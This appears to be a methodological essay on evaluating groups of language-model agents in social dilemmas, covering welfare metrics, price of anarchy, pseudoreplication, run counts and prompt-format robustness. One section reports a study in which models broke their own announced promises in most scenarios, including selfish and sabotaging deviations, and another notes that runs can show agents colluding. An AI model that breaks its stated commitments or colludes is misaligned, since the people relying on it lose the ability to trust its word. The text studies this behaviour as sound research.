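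The Gini coefficient also depends on what counts as income. In the four-player public goods game with an endowment of 20 and a multiplier of 1.6, three contributors and a free-rider earn 24, 24, 24 and 44, for a Gini of 0.13. If the evaluator subtracts the endowment from each player's income, the same behavior yields 4, 4, 4 and 24, for a Gini of 0.42.

Time to collapse can't be measured if a group's resource is still healthy when the run stops, since any collapse would have come later. Recording such runs as collapsing in the final round makes careful groups look worse than they are, so it's safer to report the share of runs that survived alongside the collapse times of the rest.

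A game's rules can make welfare and sustainability conflict. The lake's highest total requires everyone to empty it in round five, so a group that leaves fish behind loses points. Similarly, in the common pool game that Willis and colleagues use, the highest total comes from restraint in every round but the last. This scoring makes sense if the resource has no use after the run. If the lake represents something that people will keep using, the evaluator should give credit for the remaining stock.

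The cooperation rate depends on which rounds the evaluator counts. If a group of four agents holds back for two rounds and empties the lake in the third, 8 of its 12 choices while there were fish to catch were cooperative, or 67%. Over all five rounds, the rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. It becomes 80% if the evaluator also counts catching nothing from the empty lake in the last two rounds as restraint.

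### Where the scale starts

Welfare efficiency measures where a group's total falls between the worst and best totals its game allows, which puts different games on a common scale. Comparisons between games may still be unfair, because the worst total can come from behaviour that no sensible group would produce.

In the Collective Risk Dilemma of Willis and colleagues, each agent either contributes its unit towards preventing a disaster or keeps it. If at least half contribute, everyone receives 2, including those who kept their unit. With four agents, the totals for one round are as follows.

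- The best total is 10. Two agents contribute, all four receive 2, and the other two also keep 1 each.
- The worst total is 3. One agent contributes, which isn't enough, and the other three keep 1 each.
- If nobody contributes, the total is 4.

Universal defection therefore scores (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 0.14. With 64 agents, the best total is 160 and the worst is 33, which results from 31 futile contributions. Universal defection gives 64, so it scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or about 0.24. In their public goods game, universal defection is the worst possible outcome, so it scores 0 at every group size.

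The results of the study's evolution experiment, in which users copy whoever earns more, look different when placed on the same scale as the reference policies. The first three rows below come from calculating the payoffs, and the last is the experiment's result.

| Groups of 64 | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Everyone flips a coin each round | 50% | 55% | 14% |
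| Everyone cooperates | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Reported welfare efficiency | 4% | 23% | 15% |

The groups scored highest in the collective risk game and far lower in the public goods game, but comparing the scores with reference policies changes how to read them. The 23% score is slightly below what a group gets when nobody contributes, because a few agents contributed in vain. Only the common pool result is well above universal defection, and it is no better than what agents would get by flipping coins. In groups of four, the reported 57% in the collective risk game is also below the 64% that coin-flipping agents would reach.

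The correction doesn't weaken Willis and colleagues' warning about large groups, since it makes the collective risk result look worse. It would also take them little work, because they already plot always-cooperate, always-defect and random strategies on their map of how models behave. An evaluator could go further and set zero at the outcome of universal defection. That suits these three games, but it gives negative scores to groups that do worse than selfish ones, and in other games it isn't obvious what a selfish agent does. For example, in Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, a selfish agent cleans when nobody else will. Evaluators can avoid having to define selfish behavior by reporting where each reference policy falls on the published scale.

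### When more cooperation makes the group poorer

In the public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the total, so welfare efficiency equals the share of agents contributing and reporting both is redundant. The 4% in the table means that about 4% of choices were contributions.

Once there is a threshold, the two can move in opposite directions. These are the possible results of one round of the collective risk game with 64 agents:

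| Agents contributing | Cooperation rate | Total welfare | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 24% |
| 31 | 48% | 33 | 0% |
| 32 | 50% | 160 | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 128 | 75% |

A group with 31 contributors is almost as cooperative as one with 32 but gets about a fifth as much. Each contributor beyond 32 gives up one unit and benefits nobody. Models told to act for the group overshoot in this way. In a test with four players, where two contributors are enough, GPT-5.4 Mini's group-minded strategies contributed in 91% of the histories the researchers tested.

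Some of this overshoot may not be a mistake. The agents can't communicate, so they can't agree on which half should contribute, and one contribution too many lowers the total far less than one too few. The highest total also requires unequal payoffs, with contributors getting 2 and the rest getting 3, whereas universal cooperation gives everyone 2. A group that contributes too much may be guarding against disaster, sharing the burden, or miscalculating, and neither the cooperation rate nor the total shows which.

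### "Price of anarchy" has several meanings

Game theorists use the price of anarchy to measure what a group loses when each member pursues its own interest. It compares the group's best possible total payoff with its total payoff in the worst equilibrium. Researchers differ on which total goes on top. *Cities at Play* (2026), a study of how people sort themselves into urban neighbourhoods, divides the best total by the worst-equilibrium total, so 1 is ideal and higher values are worse. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) uses the inverse, so 1 is still ideal but lower values are worse.

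In a single round of the 64-agent collective risk game, each agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, so no equilibrium has a total payoff below 64. All agents defecting is an equilibrium with a total of 64, because a single contributor can't reach the threshold. The price of anarchy is 2.5 if defined as the best possible total divided by the worst equilibrium total, and 0.4 if defined as the inverse.

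Li and colleagues use "price of anarchy" to mean the total utility at the end of a simulated run divided by the best possible total. They stop the run once at least 90% of agents have stayed put for three steps. Their ratio measures how one group of agents behaved, unlike the standard price of anarchy, which is a property of the game and is the same whichever model plays it.

Li and colleagues' measure can differ widely from the price of anarchy, even in their own city. Suppose the agents crowd into five of the nine blocks, 45 in each, so that every agent has a utility of 0.6. No agent gains by moving alone, because another crowded block would give it 0.58 and an empty one 0.04. The price of anarchy, with the best total as the denominator, is therefore at most 0.6 in this city. A model whose agents spread out evenly would still get 1.0 on Li and colleagues' measure. Their ratio is useful,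 but "share of the best total" would be a clearer name for it. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) uses a measure between these two, a "generalized" price of anarchy for mixed populations in which some agents minimise their costs and the LLM agents do whatever the model produces.

Any ratio of totals also depends on which payoff counts as zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows this for road traffic, where adding the same constant to every driver's cost can change the ratio arbitrarily. In the four-player public goods game, universal free-riding yields a total of 80 and full contribution yields 128, so free-riders get 63% of the best total. If the agents' initial endowments are subtracted, the totals are 0 and 48, and free-riders get 0%. The paper proposes measuring everyone's gain from the point at which they would rather not take part. Welfare efficiency doesn't have this problem, because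 a constant added to every payoff cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a ratio can be a poor measure of a group's outcome. They divide the group's total payoff in the final round by the best possible total, and the resulting scores range from 0.001 to about 8 billion across three environments. The enormous scores come from an environment in which agents can invest without limit, so there is no true maximum to divide by.

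### Agreement without coordination

In some games the agents have no conflict at all and only need to choose the same thing. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, argue that a coordination index suits such games better than summed payoffs. If *n* agents choose among *m* options and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

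which is the chance that two agents picked at random made the same choice. Multiplying it by *m* gives a normalised version. If ten agents face five options and split six to four between two of them, the index is 0.47 and the normalised version 2.3.

Agents choosing at random average 1 on the normalised index regardless of the number of options, so random choice serves as a built-in reference policy. However, the index's maximum is the number of options, so a score of 2 means perfect agreement on a two-option question but weak agreement on a ten-option one.

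Agents can get a high index without trying to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues gave models the same questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some versions asked only for a choice, and others asked for the choice a partner would also make. When asked only to choose, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead shrank when the question called for coordination, and on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. Much of the models' agreement therefore comes from shared habit. An evaluator can subtract this baseline by first running the version that asks only for a choice, then reporting how much agreement rises when the agents have a reason to match.

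### Counting broken promises

Process measures describe how agents behave on the way to an outcome, such as whether they keep their word. Shi and colleagues built the most systematic test of promise-keeping, with nine models and six one-round games. Agents choose between two options in three of the games and pick a number from 0 to 5 in the other three.

The researchers write the promises themselves. They give one model a prompt containing the rules, its own public announcement and those of the other agents, then ask what it will actually do. The prompts describe groups of three, four or five members, but only one model answers, and the researchers score its answer as if everyone else does as announced. This gives every model the same opportunities to break its word, but only on promises it did not choose to make.

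Averaged over models, games and group sizes, agents' answers differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. An agent that ignored its announcement would average 66.7%, because the scenarios cover each possible announcement equally often and it would break half its promises in the two-option games and five sixths in the others. GPT-5-mini matched this baseline at all three group sizes, with 50% in each two-option game and 83% in each of the others. The lower overall average suggests that most models gave their promises some weight, though not much. Qwen3-30B gave them the most weight and broke 29.4%.

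An agent instructed to maximise its payout in a game with no later rounds has no reason to do what it announced. The test is therefore better evidence that a promise alone doesn't constrain what these models do than that they are inclined to deceive. Shi and colleagues take a similar view. A GPT-5.1 judge read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most models usually didn't acknowledge breaking one. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the omission is weak evidence.

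The study's most useful idea is to sort broken promises by who gains. Each rate below is the share of scenarios in which the model broke its promise in that way, counting only scenarios where it could.

| Kind of deviation | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | 27.7% |
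| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | 19.3% |

Li and colleagues similarly sort moves between city blocks by whether the agent and the whole system each gain, lose or stay the same. Both schemes distinguish a model that exploits others from one that changes its plans harmlessly, which a count of lies can't do.

But the effect on the group isn't the sum of effects calculated one agent at a time. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0, anyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does. Suppose three agents have all announced that they will volunteer. Any one of them can withdraw and gain 1 without harming the others, so each withdrawal counts as win-win. If all three withdraw, they each lose 5. GPT-5-mini took every win-win deviation in the three-agent version of this game, so three copies of it would presumably all withdraw. The classification would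 then count three win-win deviations, even though together they left every agent worse off.

The definition of a good group outcome also matters. For three of the six games, Shi and colleagues use a binary measure, such as whether anyone volunteered or whether the lake survived. For the other three they use a graded one, such as total contributions. The binary measure gives a group of five with one volunteer the same score as one where all five volunteer, although their total payoffs are 4 and 0. In the bar game, going out pays 10 if fewer than half the agents go and −5 otherwise, but the welfare measure counts the bar as overcrowded only when more than half go. If two of four agents go, each loses 5, yet the measure counts the outcome as a success.

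Binary outcomes need no scale, suit disasters that are equally bad however narrowly the group failed, and give a collapse rate that means much the same in any game. But they discard the difference between a group that took one fish too many and a group that took everything. When a graded measure is available, reporting both takes no extra work.

To learn whether broken promises hurt the group, a researcher would have to let the agents write their own announcements, have all of them act on what they read, and compare the totals in groups that kept their promises with those in groups that didn't.

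### One score or several

The best argument for a single composite score is that developers choosing between two models have to weigh the total outcome against the worst-off agent's outcome anyway, and a published formula lets others criticise how they do it. Committing to a composite score also makes it harder for researchers to report whichever measure favours their preferred model, which they can usually find if they have seven measures and haven't named a main one in advance.

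A composite score can give very different outcomes the same value. In run B, the lake is full but two agents own everything in it, while in run C there is no lake. If the score is the average of welfare efficiency and equality, run B gets (0.83 + 0.50)/2 and run C gets (0.33 + 1.00)/2, both about 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues' public goods game has a similar tie. GPT-4o scored 0.66 for closeness to the individual optimum and 0.45 for the group's total, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.36 and 0.76. Both average about 0.55, though GPT-4o looks self-interested and DeepSeek-V3 looks cooperative. The figures are rough because they come from three simulations per model. The individual score is also doubtful. With a multiplier of 1.5, the paper's formula gives a third of an agent's money as the optimal contribution when it is alone in its group, but under the payoff rule the agent does best by contributing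 everything.

An average over games also depends on where each game's scale starts. Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 average 14% over the three games, but groups in which everyone always defects would average 8%, because they would score above zero in the collective risk game and zero in the other two.

Any formula for measuring a collective outcome involves a judgement about what counts as better. In Gallego's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the goal from the group's total reward to the worst-off agent's reward cut the total by 18% and raised the worst-off agent's reward from −196 to 179. Whether that is an improvement depends on who owns the agents. Someone who owns all ten might reasonably prefer the higher total, while ten separate owners who don't know which agent they will get might well prefer the higher minimum.

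It seems better to name one main measure for each environment before the first run, report the reference policies' scores beside it, and publish each agent's payoffs so that others can weight them differently. A developer who still needs a single ranking can use minimum requirements instead of an average. For the shared translation service, the requirements might be that the service never falls below half its capacity and that every user gets at least three answers a minute. Models that meet both would then be ranked by their totals. Choosing the requirements still involves value judgements, but a high total can't make up for failing either one.

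## How many independent runs a conclusion needs

The same four agents, with the same prompt and rules, may keep a shared lake full in one run and empty it in the next. A difference between two models could therefore be due to luck, and evaluators disagree about how much data is needed to rule that out. Some count every decision or every agent as an observation, so a single run supplies hundreds. Others, including Ye and colleagues, count only whole runs.

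Treating agents rather than runs as the independent samples can change a conclusion. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, analysed one small experiment both ways. Eight agents talked to each other in each of three runs, and eight agents did not talk in each of three others. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if talking had no effect, was 0.00000006 when they counted the 48 agents and 0.10 when they counted the six runs.

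Studies commonly use few runs. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, cite a review in which nearly all the studies reported a single run. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses three runs of 200 rounds for each model and condition.

### Pseudoreplication

The underlying error is pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as independent. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it in 1984. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated wireless network that delivers a million packets. All of them cross one network layout with one random seed, so the experiment has one replication. The paper recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions, then reducing each independent run to one number before doing any statistics.

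The decisions of agents in one group depend on each other. Suppose one of four agents keeps its money in the first round of a public goods game. The others see this and contribute less, and by the third round nobody contributes. A ten-round run then contains about 35 decisions to keep the money, but most of them follow from one early choice that could have been different. An evaluator who treats them as independent will be very confident in a conclusion that the next run may contradict.

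Each decision can reasonably count as a separate observation when no decision can influence another. Shi and colleagues tested promises by giving one model a separate prompt for each scenario, so no answer could affect the next. Some whole runs, however, add no new evidence. When Zheng and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero for a budgeting question, three runs without briefs or interaction produced identical replies, which amount to one observation. And if a model writes a strategy as code, playing 10,000 games with that code measures only that strategy, though very precisely. To learn what the model tends to write, the researcher has to ask it for more strategies.

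### How much information a shared history removes

The design effect measures how far the number of agents overstates the evidence. If each run has *m* agents and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run, then

*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information about the average.

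| Correlation ρ | Design effect, 8 agents | Effective agents in a run of 8 | Effective agents in a run of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.034 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 29 |
| 0.129 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

When all agents in a run behave identically, the design effect equals the number of agents, and the run provides only one independent observation. Even a weak correlation ρ between agents limits the effective sample size, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Zheng and colleagues criticise analyses that compute confidence intervals over posts and comments from one simulated process in OASIS, a social media simulator for up to a million agents. With a correlation of 0.129, a million agents in one run would provide as much information as fewer than eight independent agents.

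Researchers can't apply this correction to a single run, because estimating ρ requires comparing the variation within runs with the variation between them.

### SocCogEval: what interaction does to identical agents

Zheng and colleagues built a test called SocCogEval to see whether interaction changes agents that start out identical. Each run has eight copies of one model, mainly Qwen3-122B, with the same instructions and settings. The copies differ only in which of two private briefs they receive about how to divide a budget, with half getting each brief. For 30 rounds, agents talk in pairs with others who have the same brief. In the Greenfield scenario they allocate $10 million in community grants, and in Riverton they allocate $5 million to help a company adopt AI.

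Before and after each run, every agent rates itself on a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers average drift over the eight agents, so each run yields one number.

In one comparison condition, agents get the briefs but never interact. In the other, each agent reasons alone for 30 rounds, making as many model calls as an interacting agent.

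| Average drift | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs only (5 runs) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefs and solo reasoning (5 runs) | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs and interaction (8 runs) | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Interaction minus briefs only | 0.92 (*p* = 0.0008) | 0.91 (*p* = 0.0039) |
| Interaction minus solo reasoning | 0.23 (*p* = 0.14) | 0.20 (*p* = 0.39) |

Interaction raised drift by about 0.92, or 0.18 points per trait. The effect remained when the researchers gave the same agents the questionnaire again with randomness set to zero, so noisy answers can't explain it. But solo reasoning reproduced about three quarters of the effect, and the data don't clearly show that having a partner adds anything. Much of the drift may come from a long history in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

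Drift in the agents' scores does not show that the scores depend on each other, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that interaction breaks the agents' independence. If interaction shifted every agent by the same amount in every run, the average would change, but one agent's score would still not help predict another's. Dependence is measured by the correlation within runs, which was −0.079 and 0.034 in the two interacting conditions, compared with 0.129 and 0.043 with briefs only. The design effect of 1.9 that the paper highlights therefore comes from agents that never exchanged a message. With five to eight runs per condition, all four estimates are compatible with zero.

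Other measurements do suggest dependence. Agents in the same discussion group came to word their views more similarly than agents in different groups did. In Greenfield runs without briefs, the difference in word overlap grew from 0.027 in round 5 to 0.109 in round 30, but it stayed flat when agents reasoned alone. Part of the growth may just come from agents picking up vocabulary in conversation.

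The effect also varies by model. With eight interacting runs and five with briefs only, drift rose by 1.6 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.11 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers kept the group size and number of rounds fixed, used a questionnaire designed for people, and didn't check whether the drift lasted or preregister their main outcome.

Counting whole runs is still the right default, for reasons that don't depend on SocCogEval. Agents in a public goods game respond directly to each other's contributions, so those contributions are probably much more correlated than answers to a personality questionnaire. An analysis of run averages is valid however strong the correlation is, but when the agents are independent and there are few runs, it is less likely to detect a real effect than an analysis of individual agents.

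### What three, four or five runs can show

An exact permutation test makes few assumptions and suits small numbers of runs. In the experiment with three runs per condition, the Greenfield runs with interaction had average drifts of 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19, and those without had 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. If the condition made no difference, all 20 ways of assigning the "interaction" label to three of the six runs would be equally likely. The actual assignment gives the largest possible difference between the groups, and swapping the groups gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

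The *p*-value of 0.10 is the lowest the test can give when comparing three runs with three, so it reflects the limits of the design and doesn't suggest that the effect is weak.

| Runs in each condition | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided *p* | Smallest *p* after correcting for 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

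An ordinary *t*-test on the same six averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. But the test assumes that run averages follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, and three runs are far too few to check this. The assumption is especially doubtful for groups that tend either to cooperate fully or to collapse.

### Testing many outcomes at once

The last column of the table matters because most studies make more than one comparison. If a researcher makes 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, there is a 54% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by multiplying each *p*-value by the number of comparisons.

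In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà have a language model write persuasive messages meant to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. They compare three ways of choosing among the messages: a full set of ethical rules, a simple filter and no restrictions. They run each condition with five seeds and compare each pair of conditions on five measures, for 15 comparisons in total. On four of the measures, every run under the full rules did better than every unrestricted run, which gives a *p*-value of 0.0079, or 0.12 after correction for the 15 comparisons.

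The differences were 4.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, so the failure to reach significance came entirely from the design. With five runs per condition, no difference, however large, could have passed the corrected threshold. One more seed per condition would have been enough if the separation had held. De Curtò and de Zarzà could also have named one main measure in advance, and its p-value of 0.0079 would then have needed no correction for the other measures. All four results would be significant under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

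The large differences are weaker evidence about language models than they seem, because the 80 agents follow a formula and the language model writes only the messages. This also makes the runs closely resemble each other. In the paper's main table, the ± figure for each average shows how much one run fluctuated over its last 15 time steps. A reader could easily mistake it for variation between runs, which the paper reports separately.

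### How many runs to plan

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the size of the effect, *d*, which is the difference between the conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each condition needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

runs. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations takes 25 runs per condition, and a difference of 0.5 takes 63. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

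The formula needs the standard deviation between run averages. Zheng and colleagues report an effect of about 1.1 in Greenfield, but they divide by the standard deviation between individual agents. Averaging eight agents partly cancels their individual differences, so the same effect is about 3.5 standard deviations between runs. An evaluator who put 1.1 into the formula would plan 13 runs per condition when a handful would be enough. If the agents within each run all behaved the same way, averaging would cancel nothing and the two figures would agree.

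Experiments that vary several factors at once can get more from each run. Hu and colleagues ran each of 36 conditions three times, which gives 54 runs with public contributions and 54 with anonymous ones. That is enough to detect an average effect of about 0.54 for this factor, but three runs are too few to say much about any single condition.

Showing that two things are the same is harder than showing that they differ. Tomašević and colleagues ran 30 simulations of a month on a technology forum and compared them with 30 real months. With samples of this size and their strict 1% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.91 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The simulations averaged 593 new threads and the real forum 569. The paper counts this as agreement because the confidence intervals overlap, but the data are compatible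 with anything from about 50 fewer threads in the simulation to about 100 more. Extra simulations would hardly narrow this range because the real months varied more than four times as much as the simulated ones.

A researcher who wants to claim that a change makes no difference should say in advance how large a difference would matter. Showing that two conditions differ by less than half a standard deviation takes about 69 runs of each, assuming the true difference is zero.

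### Groups that either thrive or collapse

Averages are a poor summary when runs end in one of two ways. Suppose half the groups using a shared resource sustain it and reach a welfare efficiency of 0.9, while the other half destroy it and reach 0.1. The average is 0.5, though no group scores near that.

With only three runs, there is a 25% chance that all of them end the same way, which would hide this pattern and make the results look consistent. If a researcher compares two identical conditions with three runs each, there is a 22% chance that one has at least two more surviving groups than the other. Their average efficiencies would then differ by 0.53 or more, which would look like a major finding.

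Reporting the survival rate separately from the efficiency of surviving groups describes the results properly, but comparing survival rates takes many runs. An experiment needs about 39 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a survival rate of 50% from one of 80% at the 5% significance level.

A few runs without a collapse are weak evidence that collapse is rare. If a group collapses with probability *q*, the chance of no collapse in ten independent runs is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is 26%, so ten runs without a collapse can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that one group in four collapses. Thirty such runs lower the upper bound on *q* to 9.5%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%. A developer who wants assurance that a disaster will be rare needs far more runs than one who wants to compare averages.

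### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can use fewer runs if they give both conditions the same random draws. In a trading environment, the buyers and sellers in run 7 would have the same reservation values under both prompts. The researcher then analyses the difference within each pair, which removes the variation due to some markets being easier than others. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of *c*, the number of pairs needed is 15.7 × (1 − *c*)/*d*². With a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 32 pairs, compared with 63 unpaired runs per condition.

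Pairing helps only with the randomness that the seed controls. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that the companies hosting their models ignored the seed. If that happened in a plain public goods game, where the replies are usually the only source of chance, pairing would gain nothing. It would also raise the smallest *p*-value an exact test can produce. The condition labels can only stay or swap within each pair, so five pairs allow 32 arrangements and a smallest *p*-value of 0.06, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs per condition.

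### When to stop

Testing for a difference after a few runs, then adding more if the result falls short, raises the risk of a false positive with every extra test. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05 will find a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by requiring a *p*-value below about 0.016 at each of the five checks, which keeps the overall rate near 5%.

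Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, reject *p*-values for simulations altogether. They argue that since researchers can keep adding runs, they can make any difference significant, however trivial. Their alternative, the Ω test, watches the variance of the outcome:

1. Do at least 30 runs and compute the variance of the outcome, divided by its mean and multiplied by 100.
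2. Add one run and compute the figure again.
3. Stop when the change has stayed below a chosen threshold, Ω, for a chosen number of runs in succession.
4. If there are several outcomes, continue until all of them have settled.

Statistical significance means little when runs are nearly free, because researchers can do enough of them to make even a trivial difference significant. Reporting the size of the difference with its confidence interval deals with this problem. But runs with language models are often not nearly free, and few researchers could afford that many with an expensive model.

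The rule also depends on the units of payoff, because it divides the variance by the mean. Recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the figure by 100 and can change how many runs the rule requires. The figure is also unstable when the mean is near zero, as it can be in versions of Clean Up where cleaning costs points. More fundamentally, each new run changes the estimated variance less than the one before, so the rule is eventually met even if the runs can't distinguish the conditions. The rule can also miss rare disasters. If 5% of groups collapse, there is a 21% chance that the first 30 runs contain no collapse and the variance looks settled.

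A better stopping rule for comparing conditions is to add runs until the confidence interval for the difference is narrow enough to be useful, say ±0.1 on the welfare scale. The interval's width doesn't depend on which condition is ahead, so the researcher has little room to stop at a favourable moment. The rule still needs a minimum number of runs, because a handful can agree by chance.

### Claims about language models in general

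A thousand runs with one model show how that model behaves. A claim about language models in general needs many models, because the model is then the unit that varies. If *k* models each play *n* runs, the variance of the overall average is

*V*(models)/*k* + *V*(runs)/(*k* × *n*)

where *V*(models) is the variance between models and *V*(runs) the variance between runs of one model. More runs per model shrink only the second term. Suppose both variances are 1 and the budget allows 90 runs. Three models with 30 runs each give a standard error of 0.59, while 30 models with three runs each give 0.21.

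Yang and Shi compared a single customer service agent with a team of three agents built from the same model, to test whether teams help less as the single agent improves. The experiment used roughly 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and phone service. Before running it, they used simulation to estimate how likely they were to detect an effect, a method that works for designs too complicated for a formula. They generated 400 artificial datasets for each assumed effect, ran the planned analysis on each and counted how often it found the effect. They estimated a 94% chance of detecting a decline of 3 percentage points in the team's advantage for every 10-point improvement in the single agent.

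The real estimate was a decline of 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decline of 15.1 to an increase of 6.8, so the study couldn't answer its question. The artificial datasets had included variation between tasks, but not variation in the team's effect across models and types of service. On phone service, the team scored 81 points below the single agent with Gemini 3 Flash but only 11 below with GPT-5 mini. The variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what the sampling of tasks could explain. The interval was also wider because only 12 of the 18 planned combinations of model and service entered the main analysis. Even so, thousands more conversations with the same combinations would have done little to narrow it.

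Models aren't fully independent of one another either. Affonso found that cooperation depends partly on the developer, so five models from one company may provide little more evidence than one or two. Zheng and colleagues found a positive average effect of interaction in all five additional models they first tested, and report a *p*-value of 0.03 from a one-sided test, which counts only agreement in the expected direction. The two-sided value is 0.06, and six models would all have to agree to bring it below 0.05.

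### Matching the replicates to the claim

The figures below assume an 80% chance of success at the 5% level where they concern a difference between conditions.

| Claim | What to repeat | How many |
|---|---|---|
| This behaviour can occur | Runs | One, with a full record; a few more to rule out a software fault |
| Fewer than 5% of groups collapse | Runs, all without a collapse | 59 |
| A change has a large effect on this model's groups (*d* = 0.8) | Runs | 25 per condition |
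| A change has a medium effect (*d* = 0.5) | Runs | 63 per condition, or 32 pairs if the correlation is 0.5 |
| A change raises survival from 50% to 80% | Runs | 39 per condition |
| A change makes no important difference (less than 0.5 standard deviations) | Runs | 69 per condition |
| Language models in general behave this way | Models from different developers, with a few runs each | At least 6 if all agree, many more if they differ |

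Many researchers can't afford this many runs. Two conditions with 63 runs each would cost about $24 at the price Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini, and about $7,000 at their price for o1-preview. On OpenSocialJax, the same plan could take more than a million model calls. If every study had to meet this standard, academics would mostly test small, cheap models and leave the expensive ones that companies deploy unexamined.

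One run is enough to show that a group of agents can collude or exhaust a resource, and a developer may want to fix the problem without knowing how often it happens. This is a good reason to publish small studies, provided that their claims are modest. *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents compete or cooperate for the energy they need to stay active, attributes its few replications to limited computing power and offers its results as "evidence of possible dynamics rather than definitive claims".

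Pilots are less reliable for planning a larger study. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed value, even if outcomes follow a bell curve. Pilots that attract attention also tend to show unusually large differences, so a follow-up planned around the published effect will often have too few runs. A researcher with money for 50 runs can usually learn more from two conditions with 25 runs each than from trying to draw separate conclusions about 16 conditions with three runs each.

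## Whether results survive rewording and a change of model

With enough runs, an evaluator can rule out luck as the explanation for a difference between two conditions, but if every run used the same prompt, the result may change when the same game is described in other words. In May 2026 Ye and colleagues therefore argued that a scientific claim should be no stronger than the robustness audit behind it, a test of whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes in wording, design and model.

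Ye and colleagues point out that researchers mostly check whether a simulation resembles the world, such as whether the agents behave plausibly or the outcomes match known patterns. A simulation can pass those checks even if its result depends on a seemingly trivial choice, such as whether an agent is described in sentences or bullet points. In a group, the other agents read one agent's altered reply, so a small difference can grow over the rounds, which Ye and colleagues call a butterfly effect.

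### One persona in three layouts

Their main evidence comes from a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. Each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt includes a persona with instructions to maximise long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

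In the May paper, GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 76 percentage points between the prose and the list. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. An October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly different estimates and adds the comparison with the table.

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
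|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list. The list also changes the wording slightly, by making "while staying competitive" a separate instruction. But the table repeats the list's instructions word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with it, so the layout must account for most of the gap. A researcher who compared only prose with a table would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was robust to the change in format and Gemini wasn't.

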